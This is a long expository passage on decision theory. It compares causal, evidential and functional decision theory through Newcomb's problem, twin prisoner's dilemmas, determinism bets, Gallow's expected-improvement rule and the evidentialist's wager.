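1. The opaque box already contains either $1,000,000 or nothing.
2. If it contains $1,000,000, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one.
3. If it contains nothing, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one.
4. What the opaque box contains does not depend causally on what the agent takes.
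5. If one act yields more than another in every possible state, and the states don't depend causally on the act, one should choose the act that yields more.

Therefore the agent should take both boxes.

The argument needs the condition about causal dependence. Without it, the student's argument against studying for the exam would be sound too.

Evidentialists accept premises 1 to 4 and reject premise 5. They trust dominance reasoning only when the states are *evidentially* independent of the act, meaning that the act gives no information about them. The contents of the box are not independent in this sense, because the million is 99% likely to be there given one act and 1% likely given the other.

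One can also divide the possibilities by whether the forecast is right. Taking one box then yields $1,000,000 if the forecast is right and nothing if it is wrong, while taking both yields $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. Neither act is better in both states, so neither dominates. These states are evidentially independent of the act, because the forecast is 99% likely to be right either way. But they depend causally on the act, because if the forecast was "one box", taking one box makes it right and taking both makes it wrong. Each side can therefore describe the problem with states that are independent in the sense it prefers. Dominance reasoning can't settle which sense matters, but it shows that the two sides disagree about premise 5.

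Causalists sometimes defend that premise by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever she sees, she will want the agent to take both boxes, and the agent knows this without asking her. An evidentialist can agree that her advice suits what she sees, but 99% of the people who follow such advice have a friend looking at an empty box.

The philosopher Howard Sobel thinks taking both boxes is right even if the predictor can't err, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees. Someone who takes one box is then certain to get the million, but would still have got $1,000 more by taking both. Some people who would take both boxes from a fallible predictor think one box is plainly right if the predictor is infallible, because the choice is then between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

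Newcomb problems can arise without an exotic predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated people each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If they also know that they think alike, each one's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate, but has no influence on whether the other does. Gibbard and Harper, and later David Lewis, pointed out that each player then faces a Newcomb problem, with the other player's act in place of the forecast.

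### Making "what the act would do" exact

Premise 4 depends on an idea of causal dependence that the argument leaves undefined. Causal decision theorists have made it exact in several ways.

Stalnaker's proposal, which Gibbard and Harper adopted, has this formula:

U(A) = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(if I were to do A, o would happen) × u(o and A)

In Newcomb's problem, "if I were to take one box, I would get a million" is true exactly when the million is already there, so its probability is p. The formula then gives the causal values above.

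The formula can misvalue options whose outcomes depend on chance. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. The buyer would lose either $99 or $100. But there may be no fact about how the coin would land if the buyer took the bet. If so, neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, both have probability zero, and the formula values the bet at zero, the same as declining it.

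Brian Skyrms avoided such conditionals by separating what the agent can influence from what the agent can't. Let K be a full description of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence, and C a description of the factors within it:

U(A) = the sum, over all K, of P(K) × (the sum, over all C, of P(C | K and A) × u(C and K and A))

For the coin, the inner sum is 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, which is the right price for the bet. In the herb example, K is whether the person has the gene and C is whether they fall ill. Chewing is worth −45 to a carrier and −5 to anyone else, so its causal value is 0.5 × (−45) + 0.5 × (−5) = −25, as before. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) uses the same layout to show how little the two theories differ. Replacing P(K) with P(K | A) gives the evidential value, which for chewing is 0.8 × (−45) + 0.2 × (−5) =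 −37.

Lewis (1981) used what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one specifies in full which of the outcomes that matter to the agent would be affected by what the agent does now, and in what way:

U(A) = the sum, over all dependency hypotheses K, of P(K) × u(K and A)

In Newcomb's problem there are two dependency hypotheses. On one, taking one box would bring $1,000,000 and taking both would bring $1,001,000. On the other, the amounts would be $0 and $1,000. Where chance is involved, a dependency hypothesis describes what the chances would be if the agent did each act, so Lewis's formula also applies to the coin case.

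The last version is the intervention formula for causal value, which weights each outcome by P(o | do(A)). If the agent's character influences both the forecast and the choice, setting the choice from outside removes the arrow from character to choice, so the probability of the million stays at p.

### Where the versions differ

These formulas usually agree. Gallow proves that, given some assumptions about how one describes outcomes, Stalnaker's and Lewis's formulas match if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would bring. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, notes that philosophers generally treat the versions as equivalent, but that Pearl is less sure.

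The versions differ in how they divide up the possibilities. Lewis's formula fails if one puts the wrong states in place of K. If the states are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the formula yields the evidential values, 990,000 and 11,000. Lewis therefore allowed only dependency hypotheses. Joyce thought every version of the theory then available worked only for decisions described in a particular way, which makes the theory harder to apply in ordinary life. He and others have since proposed formulas that give the same answer however one divides the possibilities.

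The versions can also assign different values when an agent has foreknowledge of a chance event. Suppose a reliable oracle reveals that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads. Lewis's formula uses this information to value a bet on heads. Another version uses only the chances that would hold if the agent placed the bet, so it ignores the tip and gives heads a probability of 50%.

Ordinary conditionals are also ambiguous. "If Solomon were to send for her, he would be the kind of king who loses his throne" sounds true when read as an inference from the act back to its causes. The intervention formula excludes that reading.

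A stranger difficulty arises if the laws of nature and the early state of the universe settle everything that happens. Someone who declines a bet could then have taken it only if a law had failed or the early universe had been different. According to Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, standard theories of conditionals have to accept one of these. Suppose they accept that a law would have failed, and the bet is that no law ever fails. A woman who is sure of the laws, and sure that she will decline, must then think that she would lose the bet if she took it. Gallow proposes a theory on which neither the laws nor the early universe would have been different.

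### Hedden on causing and making a difference

None of these formulas simply adds up the good things an act causes. Suppose a swimmer is in trouble and two people are each holding a rope. If the first doesn't throw hers, the second will throw his. Her throw would cause the rescue, but the swimmer would be just as safe without it. If throwing has even a slight disadvantage for her, causal decision theory recommends that she leave the rescue to him.

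Things an act doesn't cause can also count in deciding whether to do it. The note *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* describes Frank, who cares about speaking the truth for its own sake. Making a statement doesn't cause it to be true, so a theory that counted only effects would wrongly ignore his wish.

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Brian Hedden argued that the better theory evaluates acts by what would happen if one performed them, rather than by what they would cause, and that it deserves its own name. Gallow replies that this has always been the most popular version of causal decision theory. Stalnaker used the formula Hedden prefers, and so did Gibbard and Harper. Lewis wrote his dependency hypotheses as sets of conditionals, and even Skyrms, who distrusted ordinary conditionals, accepted a version of his own theory that used them. If Gallow's reading is correct,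 Hedden's argument corrects a common description of causal decision theory but doesn't change what the theory recommends.

### Bacon on actual value

Andrew Bacon (2022) starts from the idea that expected value should be an estimate of actual value. A $10 bet on heads has an actual value of $10 if the coin will land heads and nothing if it won't, and its expected value is one's best estimate of that amount. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon concludes that only causal decision theory maximises the expectation of actual value.

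Newcomb's problem illustrates the argument. If the million is there, the actual values of taking one box and taking both are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. If it isn't, they are $0 and $1,000. The agent estimates these values by weighting the two cases by how likely each is, which gives the causal values. The evidential value of $990,000 for one box requires the million to be 99% likely, but the evidential value of $11,000 for both boxes requires it to be 1% likely, and nobody can hold both opinions at once about what is in the box now.

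An evidentialist can reply that "actual value" here means what one *would* get from an act, including an act one isn't going to perform, so the definition already contains the causal theory's conditional. The 990,000 is instead an estimate of how much the agent will get given that the agent takes one box, which is a reasonable thing to estimate. Given Bacon's argument, evidentialists must give up the idea that every option has a value fixed by how things are now, but they may not mind giving it up.

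### Vassend on doing nothing

Vassend looks for an advantage of causal decision theory in everyday cases, where no one predicts anything. A greenhouse vent can illustrate the kind of system he considers. Half the days are hot and half are cold, and the plants do well when the vent is open on hot days and shut on cold ones. An automatic mechanism gets this right 90% of the time. A gardener who can't tell what the weather will be could jam the vent open or shut, but either setting would suit only half the days, so it is better to leave the mechanism alone.

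The gardener's reasoning seems to use two claims: going to the cinema makes no difference to how the plants will do, and jamming the vent makes them less likely to do well. Both are true in terms of interventions. Leaving the vent alone keeps the plants' probability of doing well at 90%, and either intervention lowers it to 50%.

Vassend argues that an evidentialist can't express both claims. For an evidentialist, "makes no difference" has to mean that the probability given the act equals the probability before one knows which act occurs. But the earlier probability is an average over the possible acts. If the gardener is 20% likely to meddle, it is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, so learning that he will go to the cinema raises it to 90%. If every other act lowers the probability, doing nothing has to raise it. (The exception is a gardener who is certain not to meddle, which the proof overlooks.)

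The natural reply is to accept that leaving the vent alone is good news compared with not knowing what the gardener will do. Vassend thinks this reply gives up too much, because the gardener can no longer set his probability that the plants will do well by looking at how often they have done well before, but must first allow for his own possible meddling. Vassend adds that evidentialists can't use whatever conditional probabilities causal reasoning supplies, because they could then give the causal answer in the smoking case as well, and the two sides would no longer disagree.

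But the evidentialist does not need to borrow anything here, because the 90% comes from days when nobody touched the vent. It is already the probability of success given that the gardener leaves the vent alone. On both theories, he should go to the cinema. The argument shows at most that causal decision theory describes his reasoning more naturally.

### Managing the news

Lewis's best-known charge against evidential decision theory is that it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", as if people could escape a danger by not looking at it. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the charge but don't think Newcomb's problem proves it. Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box. An agent who follows it considers what would happen if their decision procedure had a different output everywhere it is run or imitated, including in the predictor's forecast. On that view, taking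 one box has nothing to do with seeking good news.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended evidentialists by distinguishing good news from pleasant beliefs. A real ostrich would take a pill that made it believe everything was fine, but evidential decision theory doesn't recommend the pill. A herb-chewer who took a pill that made them feel sure they had good genes would still have a 42% risk of illness, and the calculation uses the probability the chewer has now, before the pill takes effect.

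### Refusing free information

Evidential decision theory can, however, recommend paying to avoid information. Suppose that the experimenters in Newcomb's problem offer to open the opaque box before the agent chooses, and that the predictor foresaw how she would respond to this as well. If she looks, she will take both boxes whether she sees the million or nothing, because her choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains. Looking therefore has an evidential value of $11,000. If she doesn't look, she will take one box, which has an evidential value of $990,000. By her own standards, an evidentialist should pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version of this case, keeping it closed costs $1.

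A causalist takes both boxes in any case, so she has no reason to pay. More generally, write e for what she might learn by looking. If looking doesn't influence the states K, and she updates her probabilities in the standard way, then

the sum, over all e, of P(e) × (the highest value, over all acts A, of the sum of P(K | e) × u(K and A)) ≥ the highest value, over all acts A, of the sum of P(K) × u(K and A)

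The left side is the value of choosing after looking, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be lower, because whatever she learns, she can still choose the act she would have chosen without looking. The value she gives each act now is also the average of the values she might give it after looking, so she doesn't expect to regret her later choice. The evidentialist's values don't average this way. She now rates taking one box 979,000 higher than taking both, but she knows that after looking she will rate it 1,000 lower, whatever she sees.

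In *Only CDT values knowledge* (2024), Nielsen used the point to argue for causal decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his result shows that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

An evidentialist can answer that refusing to look is ordinary prudence. Someone who leaves a credit card at home accepts a small loss to prevent a later choice that now looks bad, and the agent who keeps the box closed does the same. Isaacs and Levinstein partly accept this answer, so they don't consider the case the most troublesome one for evidentialists.

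Another reply is that free information may not always be worth having. Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that the principle that it always is conflicts with two plausible views: that a person's evidence can include substantial facts about the outside world, and that rational people update by conditional probability. If the principle has exceptions anyway, an evidentialist's violation of it is less damning. But the doubts Das raises don't depend on acts being signs of what they can't affect, so they don't explain why an evidentialist should give up $979,000 to avoid a look inside a box.

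### A case where no later choice is at stake

Isaacs and Levinstein designed their main example to rule out the answer from prudence. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will torture him if it lands tails and let him go if it lands heads. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that the light in any later round is red too. His captors then erase his memory. He is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red.

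In a refined version, a second coin decides which of the two lights is bright and which is dim. John then never has the same experience twice, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when one can't tell two moments apart. Suppose he sees a dim red light. Among 2,000 prisoners in his position, 1,000 with tails and 1,000 with heads, the numbers who see one are as follows.

| | With tails | With heads | Share facing torture |
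|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

In each group, 9% would have seen a red light and then a green one. Paying turns the green light red, and half the time that light is the dim one, which adds 45 prisoners to each column. Because half of these prisoners are safe and half are doomed, a dim red light becomes slightly weaker evidence that a prisoner is doomed. John's probability of torture is 3.3 percentage points lower given that he pays, and he pays at most $2 in total. Paying therefore has the higher evidential value if he would pay more than about $60 to avoid torture.

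In both rows, the captors torture 1,000 of the 2,000 prisoners. John can't affect the coin, so causal and functional decision theory both recommend keeping the dollar. If he pays, he is buying extra false alarms to make each alarm weaker evidence. This doesn't protect him from a future mistake, because no later choice depends on what he sees.

Evidentialists could block the recommendation by adding Jeffrey's requirement that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that the act must still look best assuming one has already decided on it. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the requirement would probably change the result, but reject it because it sometimes rules out every available act.

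Evidentialists could also accept the recommendation to pay. Among prisoners who see a dim red light, those who pay do face torture less often, and John knows that he has seen one. The same kind of comparison gives taking one box its value of 990,000. But people who take one box also end up richer overall, which evidentialists often cite in their favour, whereas prisoners who pay are tortured just as often overall as those who don't, and have less money.

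## Arguments for choosing by evidential value

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. In 1981 David Lewis, who favoured taking both, reported that his opponents taunted him by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

### The argument from success

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned the taunt into an argument, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes. In outline:

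1. On average, people who take one box end up richer than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. So causal decision theory recommends an option that foreseeably does worse.
4. A rational rule does not recommend an option that foreseeably does worse.

Therefore causal decision theory is not a rational rule.

Causalists accept the first two premises, which follow from the description of the problem, but they have reason to dispute the fourth. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that an option's average return is the same as its evidential value, with dollars as utility. If "does worse" means "has a lower average return", premise 4 restates evidential decision theory, which no causalist will grant. The argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation: people who take one box are richer, and the best explanation is that they choose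 better.

Wells develops a different explanation, which he credits to Gibbard and Harper. Suppose an observer puts the million in the opaque box for anyone with blue eyes, and blue-eyed people take one box while everyone else takes both. The people who take one box are again much richer, but their eye color is the reason, and each of them gives up $1,000 for no gain. Now suppose Newcomb's predictor scans brains for some neural property common among people who take one box. People with the property usually face a full box and those without it usually face an empty one, so the two groups never had the same opportunities.

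The comparison is imperfect because people know their eye colour, so evidential decision theory also tells them to take both boxes in the blue-eyes case. A blue-eyed person who does so regularly collects $1,001,000. In Newcomb's problem the agent knows of no such fact, and hardly anyone who takes both boxes finds a million.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, disputes the claim about opportunities. Jones can press M, which does nothing, or O, which pays him $1,000. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a pattern without which Jones never decides to press M. If the chip detects the pattern, Black resets the machine so that either button also pays $1,000,000. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones could have had the million, because nobody was stopping him from pressing M and Black had made sure that he couldn't press M without getting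 a million.

The argument is aimed at people who already think, as many philosophers do in debates about free will, that someone like Black can take away a person's opportunities by standing ready to intervene. A causalist can still deny that Jones could have pressed M, on the grounds that his brain never showed the pattern. But then Jones had no real choice between the buttons, and it is hard to see the point of advising him to press O.

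### Wells's fair game

If the opportunities are what's wrong with the argument from success, a fair game should show who really chooses better. Wells constructs one. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. After the coin has landed, a predictor forecasts which she will do and sets a light:

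- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "free", the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and the forecast is "pay", the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

The agent may look at the light before she decides about the box, or she may pay a $2,000 fee to decide without looking. If the predictor never errs, the evidential values, leaving out the fee, are:

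| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Without looking | −2,000 | 1,000 |
| Light on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Light off | −3,667 | −4,000 |

In the "light on" row, if she pays, the forecast was "pay", and with that forecast the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying therefore indicates a certain gain of $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the forecast was "free". With that forecast, a cheque always turns the light on and a bill does so half the time, so the chance of a cheque is two thirds and her expected gain is 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667.

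An evidentialist who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees. She foresees this, so she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 a game on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 a game on average. Both face the same odds from the coin, so Wells concludes that the evidentialist is poorer because she chooses badly. The result also holds for a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

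The evidentialist would avoid the loss if she could commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells answers that causalists can't commit in advance either, yet they do better.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed argues that Wells conflates several decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each of them. He also claims to have a case in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but end up poorer. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's central complaint is that the two players differ when they decide about the fee, because each knows which theory she will follow later. This matters because, as the table shows, an evidentialist who looks will then pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average, so the best result she can get from her first choice is a loss of $1,000. A causalist who looks will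 gain $1,000.

Weatherson doubts that evidentialists can consistently make this complaint. The players in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about their situation, since one expects a full box and the other an empty one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument from success is unfair as well. Ahmed could reply that differences in beliefs about one's own later choices are special. Even so, the evidentialist has to explain why it is sensible to follow a theory when she would pay $2,000 to stop herself from applying it to new evidence.

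### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

The dispute looks different when a copy of the agent takes the predictor's place. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between a woman and her perfect psychological twin, who decide in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect and know that they think alike. The woman's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
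|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, so causal decision theory recommends defecting, and two causalist twins get $1,000 each. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, and two evidentialist twins get $1,000,000 each.

Should the woman treat this correlation like the one between the herb and the gene? The two causal graphs have the same shape, and the common cause in this one is the twins' shared psychology.

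But reasoning affects the two correlations differently. A carrier of the gene who talks herself out of chewing still has the gene, so figures from ordinary chewers may be poor evidence about people who reason as she does. In the twin case, an argument that persuades the woman to cooperate will persuade her twin too. Her choice is therefore evidence of her twin's choice however she reaches it, which makes the twin case a much better one for evidentialists.

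Yudkowsky and Soares give a second reason to separate the predictor case from the lesion case, which is that the two differ even by causal standards. If a causalist can bind herself to taking one box before the predictor acts, she will do so, because her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. If a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, she will refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that commitment wouldn't protect her from cancer.

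A causalist can accept both points and still defect. The first shows that the woman's choice is strong evidence, which she never denied. The second shows that a promise can be worth making early, while it can still influence the predictor. Neither shows that she can now influence a twin in another room. But each twin can see that this reasoning costs them both nearly a million dollars.

### Betting on the past and the laws of nature

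Ahmed has also devised problems for causal decision theory that rely on determinism instead of predictors or twins. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. McNamara gives a simple example in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. A woman who is certain of determinism may take a bet that pays her $1 if the past and the laws determine that she takes it, and costs her $1 if they don't. She should obviously take it. But she can't influence the past or the laws, so causal decision theory uses the same probability p that they determine she takes the bet, whichever choice it evaluates. The causal value of taking the bet is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If she starts out thinking that she will probably decline, this value is negative, and the theory recommends declining a bet that she is certain to win if she takes it.

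In the version that Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses, the causal recommendation doesn't depend on p. The woman must either raise her arm or keep it down, and the payoffs depend on what yesterday's state of the universe and the laws determine:

| | They determine that she keeps it down | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

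Raising her arm is better by $9 in each column. If p is the probability of the first column, the causal values are 11p − 1 for raising it and 11p − 10 for keeping it down. But if determinism is true, she can never collect the $10, because she would have to raise her arm when the past and the laws determine that she keeps it down. She is certain to lose $1 if she raises it and to win $1 if she keeps it down, so the evidential values are −1 and +1. Kment, who thinks causalists are right about Newcomb's problem, agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down.

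The other bet concerns the laws themselves. The woman is almost certain of L, a statement of deterministic laws. She can bet on L or against it, and either bet pays $1 if she wins. On the usual theory of conditionals, a different choice would have required a small violation of the laws. Suppose that L is true and she bets on it. If she had bet against it, L would have been false, and she would have won that bet too. She must therefore think that betting against L is at least as likely to pay as betting on it, so causal decision theory permits her to bet against L even though she is almost certain to lose.

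The rival theory, according to which the past would have been different instead, gives sensible answers to both of Ahmed's bets. But Kment shows that the problem returns if we reword the arm bet to be about what yesterday's *actual* state implies under whatever laws hold.

Kment proposes changing the theory so that the woman evaluates an act by what happens in possible situations where she performs it and everything her decision doesn't influence is as it actually is. She should also assume that the act is compatible with those facts. If she is certain that facts beyond her influence settle what she does, she should use the evidential values. If she is certain that they don't, she should use the causal ones, and if she is unsure, she should take a weighted average. This gives the right answer about her arm, but it also implies that someone certain of determinism should value Newcomb's boxes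 evidentially. Kment accepts that his theory departs from the orthodox one in some versions of Newcomb's problem, and he replaces the dominance principle with a more limited one.

McNamara wants to keep more of the original theory. He notes that the same conditional can be true in one conversation and false in another. Fred steps back from the edge of a roof, and someone says that if he had jumped, he would have died. A friend answers that Fred would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Both seem to say something true. McNamara argues that causal decision theory gives the wrong advice about Ahmed's bets because it doesn't account for such shifts, and that a version that does recommends the sensible bets.

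Others, including Joyce, have questioned whether these are real decisions, because someone facing such a bet may be unable to see herself as free. That may be so, but people who believe in determinism make decisions every day. The bets are good evidence against an unrestricted dominance principle but weaker evidence for evidential decision theory, since both repairs give the right answers without requiring us to use that theory for every decision.

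### Acts that are signs of their own harm

The philosopher Andy Egan published another kind of counterexample in 2007. In it, Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without them, but not enough to die for it. He is confident that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, his own death is worth −90, and not pressing the button is worth 0. Suppose also that 95% of people who press the button are psychopaths, compared with 5% of people who don't. Paul is initially almost sure that he won't press it, so he puts the chance that he is a psychopath at about 5%. The causal value of pressing is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = 5, which is better than 0. The evidential value is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85, which is worse than 0. Most people think that Paul should not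 press the button.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is a sign that the opaque box is empty, but it still brings in an extra $1,000. Paul's pressing the button is a sign that pressing it will kill him, which is much harder to dismiss as mere bad news.

A causalist can answer that Paul should keep updating as he deliberates. As he leans towards pressing, he should become less sure that he isn't a psychopath. Once he thinks he is more than about 5.6% likely to press, the chance that he is a psychopath passes 10%, and the causal value of pressing falls below 0. He then leans away from pressing, which lowers that chance and makes pressing look good again. If his opinion settles at the balance point, both options are worth 0, so the theory no longer recommends pressing but still permits it.

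### Gallow's two kinds of news

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow concludes that a good theory must take account of some of the news an act brings. It should count news about how much good the act itself will do, but ignore news about how good the world already is.

His version of Newcomb's problem makes the first half of this attractive. A game show offers a sure $10,000 behind one door and, behind another, $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the contestant to leave the $10,000. The predictor is right only 51% of the time. Leaving the $10,000 has an evidential value of $510,000, compared with $500,000 for taking everything. But that advantage comes entirely from the evidence the choice gives about what the producers have already put behind the second door.

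For a choice between two acts, A and B, write K for the facts that the agent can't influence. The expected improvement from A is

the sum, over all K, of P(K | A) × (u(K and A) − u(K and B))

The probabilities take account of what A indicates, as in evidential decision theory, but they weight only the difference that A makes compared with B. Gallow recommends the act with the greater expected improvement:

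| Choice | Expected improvement | Recommended act |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes +1,000, one box −1,000 | both boxes |
| Herb example | chewing +5, not chewing −5 | chewing |
| Paul's button | pressing −85, not pressing −5 | not pressing |

The rule also gives steady advice where ordinary causal decision theory does not. In one of Gallow's examples, Death has predicted whether a man will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in the city he predicted. If the man goes to Damascus, there is a 90% chance that Death is there, and if he goes to Aleppo, a 60% chance. Causal decision theory favours Aleppo if the man thinks he is less than 80% likely to go there, and Damascus if he thinks he is more than 80% likely to go to Aleppo, so its advice changes as he becomes confident that he will follow it. If survival is worth 10, the expected improvements are −2 for Aleppo and −8 for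 Damascus, whatever he expects to do, so Gallow recommends Aleppo.

The rule does not deal with Ahmed's bet on the past. If one treats what the past and the laws determine as a fact beyond the woman's influence, raising her arm has an expected improvement of 9 and keeping it down −9. A follower of Gallow would need to repair the theory there too. The theory also needs a further rule for choices among three or more acts, and in unusual cases of that kind it recommends an act that does less good than some alternative whatever the facts are. Gallow thinks this is sometimes the right answer, but few causalists will agree.

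Weatherson uses Gallow's theory to turn the argument from success against evidentialists. A player sees a coin toss and then says "up" or "down". A demon, who can't see the coin but has reliably predicted the player's strategy, tries to guess how it landed. The player's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
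| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, an evidentialist says "down", which tells the demon how the coin landed and earns her 44, so her average is 42. A follower of Gallow's theory says "up" after tails as well. The demon learns nothing from this announcement and guesses at random, so the average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. Ahmed's complaint about Wells's game doesn't apply here, because both players hold the same beliefs when they see tails.

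Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently rely on the argument from success, because which theory's followers end up richer varies from game to game for reasons unrelated to the choice in dispute. For example, changing the 400 to anything below 60 puts the evidentialist ahead, even though this payoff is possible only after heads, where the two theories agree. He does not conclude that evidential decision theory is false.

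### Functional decision theory

An agent who follows functional decision theory asks which output of her decision procedure would be best, given that the output is the same wherever the procedure is run or imitated. Yudkowsky and Soares intend the theory to do well in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking case. They treat the procedure as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. They compare an agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too.

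In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model depends on the same function as the agent's choice. If the function outputs one-boxing, the box is probably full, and if it outputs two-boxing, the box is probably empty. The agent therefore takes one box, and she cooperates with her twin for the same reason. In the smoking case, the lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so her risk of cancer is the same whatever her function outputs. She therefore smokes, and she would also chew the herb.

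Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. A game would be unfair if it paid people for picking the alphabetically first option *because* it came first, since it would reward them for how they decide. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, and anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

The main objection to functional decision theory is that it can recommend what is plainly worse for people in the situation they are in. Schwarz begins his critique with a man who has committed an indiscretion and a woman who is considering blackmailing him. Suppose that he would lose 100 if exposed and 10 if he paid her, and that she sends her demand only if she predicts that he will pay. Her predictions are 99% accurate. His expected loss is then 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 if he is someone who pays and 0.01 × 100 = 1 if he is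 someone who refuses, so the theory recommends refusing. But once he has received the letter, he loses 100 by refusing and 10 by paying, and the theory still recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to receive a letter.

A defender will reply that people who refuse rarely get such letters and do better on average. This is the argument from success applied to policies instead of single acts. A critic can accept that it is better to be the kind of person who refuses and still deny that refusing is rational once the letter has come. Weatherson likewise thinks that the theory fares worst when a normally reliable predictor is known to have erred, as the blackmailer has if she writes to someone who refuses.

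The distinction between a predictor and a lesion is also unclear. Wells's predictor scans the brain for a single neural property. If that counts as a model of the agent's reasoning, she should take one box, but if it is only a sign, like the gene, she should take both. The payoffs and the reliability are the same in either case, so the theory needs an exact account of when one thing models another. It also has to explain what would follow if a function returned an output that it does not return, which is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 had a different sum.

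### Acting when unsure which theory is right

Someone who finds none of these arguments decisive still has to choose. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist in this position should usually follow evidential decision theory, even if she thinks causal decision theory is much more likely to be correct.

In the main example, one box holds a single dose of a life-saving cure, and a second box holds ten doses if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone. If the predictor is 99% reliable, the evidential value is 9.9 lives for taking only the second box and 1.1 for taking both, a difference of 8.8. The causal value of taking both is higher by one life. If the agent gives evidential decision theory a probability of only 1% and causal decision theory 99%, and weights these differences by those probabilities, the case for taking both boxes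 is stronger, at 0.99 lives against 0.088.

But an altruist also cares about lives that other people save. If many people reason as she does and face similar choices, her taking one box is evidence that they will too, which raises the evidential stakes without changing the causal stakes. Suppose her taking one box raises the probability that each of n such people will do the same by one percentage point. The evidential difference is then 8.8 × (1 + 0.01n). At n = 1,025 it reaches 99, which is enough to balance even a 1% probability. MacAskill and colleagues think the future could easily contain far more people than that.

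The argument requires the agent to hedge between decision theories, giving a theory more weight when the stakes are higher according to that theory. MacAskill and colleagues support hedging by comparing two problems. In the first, taking both boxes adds only a stick of gum, while taking one is a sign of a million doses. In the second, taking both adds a million doses, while taking one is a sign of a million doses and a stick of gum. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box in both problems, and causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in both. Yet it seems right to take one box in the first problem and both in the second. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that hedging leads to a regress, because an agent who is unsure about decision theories should also be unsure how to hedge between them.

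The stakes are not always higher for evidential decision theory, because the bad effects of some correlated choices may offset the good effects of others. Suppose the agent has an evil twin who will give his winnings to a harmful cause. If she takes one box, that is evidence that he will win too. MacAskill and colleagues reply that it would be a striking coincidence if the good and bad effects of so many correlated choices cancelled out. If the bad effects outweigh the good ones, evidential decision theory will recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes will still be higher for it than for causal decision theory.

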